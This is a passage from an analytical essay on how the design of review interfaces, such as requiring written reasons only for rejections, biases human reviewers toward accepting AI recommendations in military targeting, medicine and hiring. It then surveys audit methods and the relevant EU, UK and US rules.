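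Even the military's own records seem to have been incomplete. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it wasn't possible to determine whether AI had been involved. If so, records of those strikes could hardly show whether anyone had declined the AI's advice. Record-keeping may have improved since, but in November 2026 Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions about AI targeting for lawmakers to put to the Pentagon.

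Recording what happened after each decision would only partly solve the problem. Maven can store assessments of the damage from a strike, but these may show that a missile destroyed a truck without showing that the truck was a proper target. If a reviewer rejected the truck, there is no damage to assess. The military could therefore learn much more about whether its weapons hit what they were aimed at than about whether reviewers made the right choice.

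The missing information also makes it hard to tell what part software played in any particular strike. In February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Iran and, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. Lyngaas reports that some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. Their questions don't establish that it was, let alone that the interface design contributed. Hehir, who is highly critical of military AI, writes that the bombing has been blamed primarily on human error.

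### Seventy-two seconds for each recommendation

Probasco reports that army leaders wanted firing units to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. By March 2026, the head of a US intelligence agency said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a SoylentNews summary that credits The Register. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of about 20 people.

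If 20 people equally shared 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would get 50, or one every 72 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the 20 people in the exercises had different jobs and nobody has shown that every recommendation reaches a reviewer.

If rejecting a recommendation requires a written reason that takes two minutes, each rejection uses up the time for about 1.7 other recommendations. If reviewers still have to get through all 50, the more they reject, the less time they have to examine each one.

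| Recommendations rejected | Minutes an hour spent writing | Time left to examine each recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72 seconds |
| 10% | 10 | 60 seconds |
| 30% | 30 | 36 seconds |
| 50% | 50 | 12 seconds |

The requirement therefore takes the most time from reviewers when the software is doing badly and they most need to look carefully. At 60%, they would spend the whole hour writing. They could get that time back by accepting more recommendations, which would also help their colleagues keep up with the queue. A two-minute form that is a minor nuisance on a quiet day might give reviewers a strong reason to accept recommendations when they are busy.

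Other calculations give a faster or slower pace. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* converts 1,000 decisions an hour into one every 3.6 seconds, the time each would get if one person made them all. An essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks divides a day by the roughly 1,000 strikes that US forces carried out in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and gets 86 seconds per targeting decision.

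But 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes, and a team can work on several targets at once. Twenty reviewers sharing 1,000 targets over a full day would have about 29 minutes for each. Planners could also have examined deliberate targets long before the war began. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At that rate, the same 20 people would have roughly an hour or more per target.

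These longer times are based only on the targets that US forces struck. If reviewers had to examine ten recommendations for every strike, the 29 minutes on the first day would shrink to less than three. To say whether reviewers were rushed, we would need to know how many there were, how many recommendations they received, and how many targets they had checked in advance.

### Why the military wants fewer clicks

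Speed can be essential when a target is about to move. Vision of Humanity notes that in 2000, the head of the US Air Force's combat command wanted to destroy newly discovered targets within "single-digit minutes". Twenty years later, in the 18th Airborne Corps' first exercise with the software, passing one target from the system to a missile unit took 743 minutes. The target was a stationary inflatable tank, but a crew preparing to launch a missile probably wouldn't stay in place for 12 hours. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the time later fell to less than a minute.

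Removing steps can also reduce mistakes. Stanley says that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Each time someone copies coordinates, they may get a digit wrong, which could lead to a strike on the wrong building. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error, from collecting the data to getting permission and matching a weapon to the target. This kind of friction wastes time without requiring anyone to reconsider whether to attack.

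Removing friction could even improve scrutiny. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a reviewer can bring up the drone video, the map and nearby friendly forces on one screen, checking a target takes less effort, so it is worthwhile more often.

Accepting a target shouldn't necessarily be quick, even when the evidence is easy to find, and a screen can require some thought before approval. Manson's artillery targeter seems to have experienced something closer to the reverse, where approval was easy but the evidence was hard to find. Officials often count both easier access to evidence and easier approval as time saved, but only easier access to evidence helps the reviewer notice a mistake.

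Missile defence gives the strongest reason to act without a lengthy review. If a missile will arrive in less than a minute, a commander who uses that time to write a reason has effectively decided not to intercept it. The War on the Rocks essay points out that automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, though only within narrow limits that a person has set in advance. Those limits are harder to write for an attack on a building in a city, because deciding what is inside may require judgement that nobody can settle in advance. An officer can also usually take another five minutes to review such an attack without the delay harming anyone.

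### Where a little delay may help

A wrong strike usually can't be undone, so a military may want reviewers to decline even when they are only slightly doubtful. Suppose a wrong strike has a loss of L = 90 and failing to strike a genuine target has a loss of M = 10. Under the threshold model, if accepting and declining take the same effort, a reviewer should decline when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If declining requires a form that feels to the reviewer like an extra loss of 10, the threshold rises to 20%, and the reviewer would approve a strike that seems 15% likely to be a mistake.

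With these invented numbers, putting half as much effort on the accepting side would lower the threshold to 5%. This might prevent some wrong strikes, but reviewers would also let more genuine targets go, perhaps including some that were about to kill people. A commander defending a base and one choosing targets in a crowded city could reasonably want different thresholds, which is a reason not to give every user the same form.

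An interface can change users' sense of responsibility as well as the effort a decision takes. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004) that a computer can put moral distance between people and the effects of their weapons. They may start to feel that the computer is responsible for the decision. Moving a target from one column of a board to the next could have this effect because it looks like ordinary office work. Asking the approver to name the target and the people nearby might make the consequences harder to ignore. Cummings's argument is not evidence of how Maven's users feel, however.

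Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised similar concerns, arguing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer may approve a target without the time or information to judge it, and requiring reasons only for rejections wouldn't help.

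Large language models could make the problem worse. In Maven, they help people work through information and plan a response rather than find targets in images, Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Precise coordinates can still be for the wrong building, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that articulate recommendations with such coordinates may lead operators to defer too much.

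CSIS is more favourable, concluding that the software can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or good judgement. However, the best public evidence for its benefits is about output. In the exercises, the cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The reduction in staff is impressive, but the comparison doesn't measure how many wrong targets either cell accepted. Some of those 2,000 people must have done tedious work that software does better. Others may have spotted mistakes while copying details between systems, and a smaller cell would need another way to catch them.

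The War on the Rocks essay proposes using a second AI system to challenge each recommendation by looking for legal, ethical and strategic objections before a commander approves it. This could add scrutiny without much delay, and the commander wouldn't have to think of every objection alone. But it could also produce another stream of warnings to click through, and a commander might treat a lack of objections as proof that a target is sound. A test of the system would need to include targets with known mistakes and compare how many of those mistakes commanders catch with and without it.

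Even a careful reviewer can only judge the options on the screen. The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, uses AI agents to scan intelligence and give commanders structured options within seconds. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that people will keep authority over targeting decisions. The War on the Rocks essay describes a strike that might be lawful but would wreck secret ceasefire talks. If the software offers a commander in that position three ways to attack and no button for leaving the target alone, the commander has to go outside the software to protect the talks and explain why.

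## Which arrangements keep declining practical, and how can they be checked?

A button for leaving the target alone would let that commander decline within the software. Someone would still have to decide how much work using the button should take, and whether choosing an attack should take as much. The table compares some proposals for a reviewer who receives 1,000 recommendations and declines 50, assuming that writing a reason takes 30 seconds and forming a first judgement takes a minute.

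| Arrangement | Extra work | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for declining only | 25 minutes | Positive |
| Reason for both answers | 8 hours 20 minutes | About zero |
| Reason for both answers in the 100 most harmful cases | 50 minutes | About zero |
| Reason for both answers in a random tenth of cases | 50 minutes | About zero |
| First judgement before the advice appears | 16 hours 40 minutes | Depends on the first judgement |
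| Decline now, explain later | 25 minutes, but later | Positive, perhaps smaller |

The times are invented, but they help explain why organisations so often ask for reasons only when reviewers decline a recommendation. A form required only for those cases takes little time overall because reviewers accept most recommendations and don't have to justify any of the 950 acceptances.

### Reasons for both answers, and how to ration them

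Requiring a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for declining it removes the motive to accept just to avoid writing one. In the experiment with student proposals, this requirement also helped people tell flawed suggestions from sound ones. The main objection is the workload, because someone who has to justify 950 acceptances will soon start pasting in a stock sentence.

Software can reject repeated text, but people can get round that by changing a word. Answers are harder to fake when they differ from case to case. For example, a hospital could ask every doctor, whichever dose they choose, to enter the patient's latest kidney result and its date. The doctor has to open the file to answer, and an auditor can check the entry in seconds. A correct entry shows that the doctor looked at the result, which is the step busy reviewers tend to skip, but it doesn't show that they thought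 about it.

Checking everything equally closely may not be a good use of a reviewer's time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where the AI tended to award points wrongly. These were impressions from four small workshops, so they don't show which approach caught more mistakes.

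An organisation can ask for reasons only when a mistake would do a lot of harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are high-stakes and include 10 errors with a loss of 100 each, while the other 900 include 40 errors with a loss of 2 each. The high-stakes group accounts for 1,000 of the 1,080 in potential loss, or 93%, but requires only a tenth of the written reasons. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends a similar principle for human oversight in general. Its checklist calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).

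It is difficult to decide which cases are high-stakes. If the software's own risk estimate is used, a case wrongly rated as harmless gets no extra attention, even though reviewers are there partly to catch such mistakes. Staff can also learn where the threshold is, so a doctor might prescribe just under the dose that triggers the form. And if only people who decline high-stakes recommendations must fill in the form, the extra effort of declining will be greatest where wrong acceptances do the most harm.

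Asking for a written reason in randomly chosen cases makes the request harder to avoid, but its effect depends on when reviewers learn that a case has been chosen. If the reason box appears when a case opens, they can take care over that case and approve the others with little scrutiny. If it appears only after they answer, they have some incentive to be careful with every case, but they write the reason when they have already decided, and people tend to defend their decisions.

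Random selection also weakens, but doesn't remove, the effect of a one-sided requirement. In the earlier threshold example, a text box for declining that felt like a burden of 4 raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. If the box opened for a random tenth of refusals, the expected burden would be 0.4 and the threshold 0.52. The main objection to sampling reasons for both answers is that the burden shrinks in the same way, and a one-in-ten chance of having to write a sentence may be too small to make anyone open the file. Tao and colleagues asked their students for a reason every time, so their result doesn't show whether occasional requests would be enough.

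### What people know but can't explain

Requiring people to give reasons favours knowledge that is easy to put into a sentence. A nurse who has looked after a patient for three days may feel sure that something is wrong before any measurement has changed. In a text box, "he doesn't look right" is less convincing than "potassium 6.1" to a stranger who reads it a month later. The nurse may therefore accept advice that they have good grounds to doubt.

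Looking for reasons can also make a judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained tasters. Medicine differs from rating jam in that working through the evidence often prevents mistakes, so the experiment supports caution about written reasons but doesn't show that they should be dropped.

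One remedy is to let people decline a recommendation by choosing "I can't fully explain this", then check how often these refusals turn out to be right. This check would be more informative than a longer menu of reasons. If 60% of the unexplained refusals are correct, compared with 65% of the explained ones, banning them would lose a lot of useful knowledge. If only 10% are correct, people are probably choosing this option to avoid the text box.

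### An answer before the advice

A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the machine's. They will then notice if the recommendation differs from their own view, and the organisation gets evidence of what they would have done alone. In the experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, designs of this general kind led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, although the most effective designs were also the least popular.

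Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's recommendation can protect against bad advice, but it makes them do the whole job before getting any help. Busy reviewers may enter a throwaway answer just to reveal the advice. Those who answer seriously may become attached to their answer and reject a good correction. Medication alerts already follow this order, because the doctor enters a prescription before the warning appears, and doctors still override many warnings that they should heed.

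Reviewers' first answers help measure how they respond to the machine's advice, even if recording those answers doesn't improve decisions. Suppose reviewers were initially right and the machine wrong in 40 cases, and they kept their answer in 30. In another 100 cases, they were initially wrong and the machine right, and they switched in 80. They resisted bad advice 75% of the time and took good advice 80% of the time. If the organisation then adds a form for declining recommendations and these figures change to 50% and 90%, reviewers are accepting the machine's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

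Researchers often collect data this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used a sequential procedure, in which people can answer both before and after seeing the advice. An organisation could do the same for a sample of cases, which would take far less time than the 16 hours in the table.

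### Declining first and explaining later

When time is short, asking for an explanation before a decision takes effect can be dangerous. Aviation has long allowed the explanation to come afterward. Pilots normally have to follow air traffic control instructions, but US federal rules let them deviate in an emergency, such as smoke in the cockpit, without first getting permission. They must tell the controller as soon as possible and send the aviation authority a written report if it asks for one.

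This arrangement has features that an office may lack. Emergencies are rare, the rule gives the pilot clear authority in advance, and a pilot who makes a bad decision may die as a result. In the threshold model, the pilot feels nearly all of L and M. An insurance reviewer who wrongly accepts a denial may never hear about the patient again, so postponing the paperwork would do less to align the reviewer's interests with the patient's.

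Hospitals use a similar arrangement, called "break the glass", for patient records. Normally the software restricts clinicians to the records of their own patients. In an emergency, such as when a patient arrives unconscious, a clinician can open another record without waiting for an administrator's permission. The clinician usually sees a warning and chooses a reason first, and the system logs the access so that someone can check it later.

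Later review works only if the log is short enough to read. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a Norwegian hospital record system whose staff used emergency-style access so often that it was hardly an exception. The log was huge and most of the reasons were uninformative, so nobody could realistically audit it for misuse. The remedy there was to improve the ordinary access rules, much as a hospital might fix an alert that doctors keep overriding for good reason.

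If reviewers can postpone their explanations, they still have to write them. The targeting reviewer in the earlier example gets 50 recommendations an hour, rejects 10% and needs two minutes to explain each rejection. Explaining later would give them the full 72 seconds to review each recommendation, but they would face 80 minutes of writing after an eight-hour shift and could go home sooner by rejecting less. If the military instead asked them to explain a random tenth of all 400 decisions, the writing would still take 80 minutes, but the amount would no longer depend on how many recommendations they had rejected.

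A reviewer who explains a decision later may also know by then how things turned out. Someone who declined a recommendation that later looks sensible has a strong motive to remember having had strong doubts. A five-word note at the time, expanded later if anyone asks, would preserve some of the original reasoning without delaying the decision.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

None of these arrangements guarantees that people will use the freedom it gives them, so an organisation has to check. It can't do so from the override rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer declines exactly those 50, while another ignores the files and declines 50 at random. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second catches only about 2.5 of the wrong recommendations on average, because 5% of random refusals will land on them.

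| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations declined | 50 of 50 | About 2.5 of 50 |
| Wrong acceptances | 0 | About 47.5 |
| Wrong rejections | 0 | About 47.5 |

A manager who required an override rate of at least 5%, hoping to prove that reviewers were independent, would be satisfied with both. A fixed target would also go out of date. If an update cut the machine's errors from 50 to 10, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall to 1% even if nobody had pressured them.

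The rate also leaves out people who had a doubt but decided that acting on it wasn't worth the trouble. Some software could record part of this by logging an abandoned refusal when a doctor clicks "decline", sees the text box, closes it and then accepts. A large number of these would suggest that the form is deterring people, although some doctors will have changed their minds for good reasons. Logging would still miss doubts that never led to a click, and an anonymous survey may be the only way to learn of them.

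Raees and Papangelis focus on over-reliance and under-reliance, which correspond to the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections in the table. They excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer. A person who always agrees with a very accurate machine will score well on these measures even if they can't recognise its mistakes.

### Auditing the acceptances

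An audit of overrides alone will find wrong rejections but no wrong acceptances. Suppose auditors examine all 50 overrides and a random 50 of the 950 acceptances, and find that 2 of those acceptances were wrong. That suggests about 38 wrong acceptances in total, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 130. An organisation would need to sample many more than 50 acceptances to tell whether a new form had changed the number.

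Auditors should make their own judgement before they learn what the machine recommended or the reviewer decided. Otherwise they may defer to the software for the same reasons as the reviewer. Auditors may still disagree about what counts as a mistake, as the studies of medical overrides found, so two of them should read some of the same files.

Time spent per case is an easier warning sign to collect. Cigna's batches of denials averaged 1.2 seconds per case, which is too short for anyone to read a medical file. A longer time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully or may have been away from the desk. Reviewers can also leave the window open before clicking if managers start rewarding longer times.

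An average review time can hide cases that nobody has read. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager using software that rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. If a manager like this spent five minutes on each of 20 green candidates and two seconds on each of 180 red ones, the average would be about 32 seconds, which looks acceptable. Splitting the times by score would show how little time the red candidates received.

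The most direct way to learn what a form does is to remove it from a random selection of cases and compare both kinds of error with and without it. A hospital could show the "Reason (required)" box for a random half of its low-risk recommendations and omit it for the rest. Comparing the two groups would help show whether the box had a threshold effect or a scrutiny effect. Local tests matter because published experiments are a poor guide to a particular workplace. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Novices took part in 20 of them, and the measures researchers tried had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

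### Planting mistakes

An organisation can plant recommendations that it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. This helps because finding real errors can take months of audits, and for some decisions nobody ever learns the right answer. Airports already use similar software, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the weapon was not real.

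A reviewer who declines 12 of 20 planted errors has caught 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so the reviewer might miss most mistakes or catch more than three-quarters of them. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. An organisation with 50 reviewers could get a useful estimate for the whole group by giving each reviewer a few planted errors, but it couldn't rank individuals fairly from so few.

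The result also depends on which mistakes the organisation plants. In the experiment with emissions figures, participants caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the figures that broke the reporting rules, so the same people would do very well on a test full of wrong digits and poorly on one about rules. Ideally the planted mistakes would resemble the errors the software makes, but an organisation that knew those errors well could often fix them. The test also needs a matching set of recommendations that the organisation knows are right, because anyone can catch every planted mistake by declining everything.

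Planting errors can change the behaviour it measures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted errors make errors more common, which could keep reviewers alert, but a test with many of them would overestimate how well reviewers ordinarily do. In the 1,000-recommendation example, 20 planted errors would raise the share of errors from 5% to about 7%, which is probably tolerable.

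The more serious problem is that a reviewer may accept a planted mistake. A false bag image disappears after the screener responds, but a false dosing recommendation could reach a real patient. The software would have to cancel the accepted order before a pharmacist could act on it, and that safeguard might fail. Using an invented or historical patient avoids this danger, but the doctor still spends time on a test case while real patients wait. A court has an even stronger reason to keep planted mistakes out of live work, because a real defendant given a false score could lose their freedom. Planted mistakes in strike recommendations should be used only in exercises.

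To be fair to staff, managers could tell them in advance that some cases will be tests, without saying which, and reveal each planted error soon afterwards. If managers use a score based on 20 cases to discipline people, reviewers may protect themselves by declining anything unusual. Even without punishment, someone who has found several fake errors may trust the real advice less and start rejecting correct recommendations. An organisation therefore needs to track how often reviewers wrongly reject real advice during the tests.

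The ICO's *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit, includes "mystery shopping", in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO lists this as an option to consider, not as a step it expects organisations to take.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives reviewers the power to decline a machine's recommendation, but mostly leaves employers free to make them fill in a form each time they do. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and must enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require declining to be as easy as accepting, although a regulator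 could argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system if disagreeing with it brings a penalty.

One paragraph of Article 14 makes accepting a machine's output harder than declining it. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Setting the match aside requires no such confirmation. But EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, and those are some of the areas where a false match can do great harm.

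These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Critics doubt that awareness of automation bias will achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That matters for friction because hospitals often decide whether a reason box appears and how many cases each doctor gets. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticizes the Act for assuming that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities" when research shows how easily they start approving recommendations without scrutiny.

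The EDPS gives more attention in its advice to how difficult or risky it is for operators to decline a recommendation. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises the advice as saying that operators should have the authority to act independently without fear of repercussions. The EDPS also calls it a myth that operators can easily override a system, and blames poor interfaces and late or unclear information, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025). However, this is guidance, and it sets no limit on clicks, forms or waiting.

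Under UK law, a decision with significant effects counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and the organisation must then provide extra safeguards. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (updated in March 2026), says the reviewer should understand the system, have the discretion and authority to change the outcome, and consider the relevant facts before the decision takes effect. These conditions have to hold for every decision, so an organisation could check a sample of the written reasons, but it couldn't review only a sample of cases and treat them all as human decisions.

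The ICO applied this test to the hiring manager who glanced at the red candidates, and concluded that the rejections were solely automated even though a human had clicked the button. This partly answers an objection from EPIC, an American privacy organisation, which fears that the ICO's guidance lets organisations escape the rules by having a person press a button while the machine makes the real decision.

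The draft guidance is mainly about whether reviewers can decline and really consider doing so. Older ICO advice deals more directly with what might deter them from declining. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes it as saying that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the AI, and that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the output. The audit toolkit adds that reviewers need a manageable caseload, which makes checking less of a burden.

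But the toolkit also tells organisations to keep a log of overrides "including the reasons why". A company that follows this literally could end up asking for reasons only from people who decline a recommendation. Elsewhere the toolkit recommends recording reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, which would fit better with treating accepting and declining equally. A statutory code that courts must take into account could settle the matter, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

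In the United States, a 2024 federal rule known as HTI-1 requires certified health record software to let users give electronic feedback on evidence-based recommendations. The software must also let the hospital export that feedback with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Recording the action taken makes it possible to study acceptances as well as overrides. But the feedback requirement doesn't extend to predictive models, and hospitals can decide whether to require comments for accepting, declining, both or neither. The rule therefore helps with measuring decisions but doesn't address how much more effort it takes to decline than to accept.

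In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing more than half of its certification criteria, along with the "model cards" that describe how predictive tools work. The public could comment until February 2026. Fewer requirements might save software companies money, but the proposal sets no standard for how much effort declining a recommendation should take.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be understandable to trained operators and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so much of what its users do may fall outside the directive. Even where the directive applies, it protects the opportunity to exercise judgement but doesn't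 require approving and rejecting a target to take equal effort. A weapon might still comply if its operator could approve a target with one click but had to write for two minutes to reject it.
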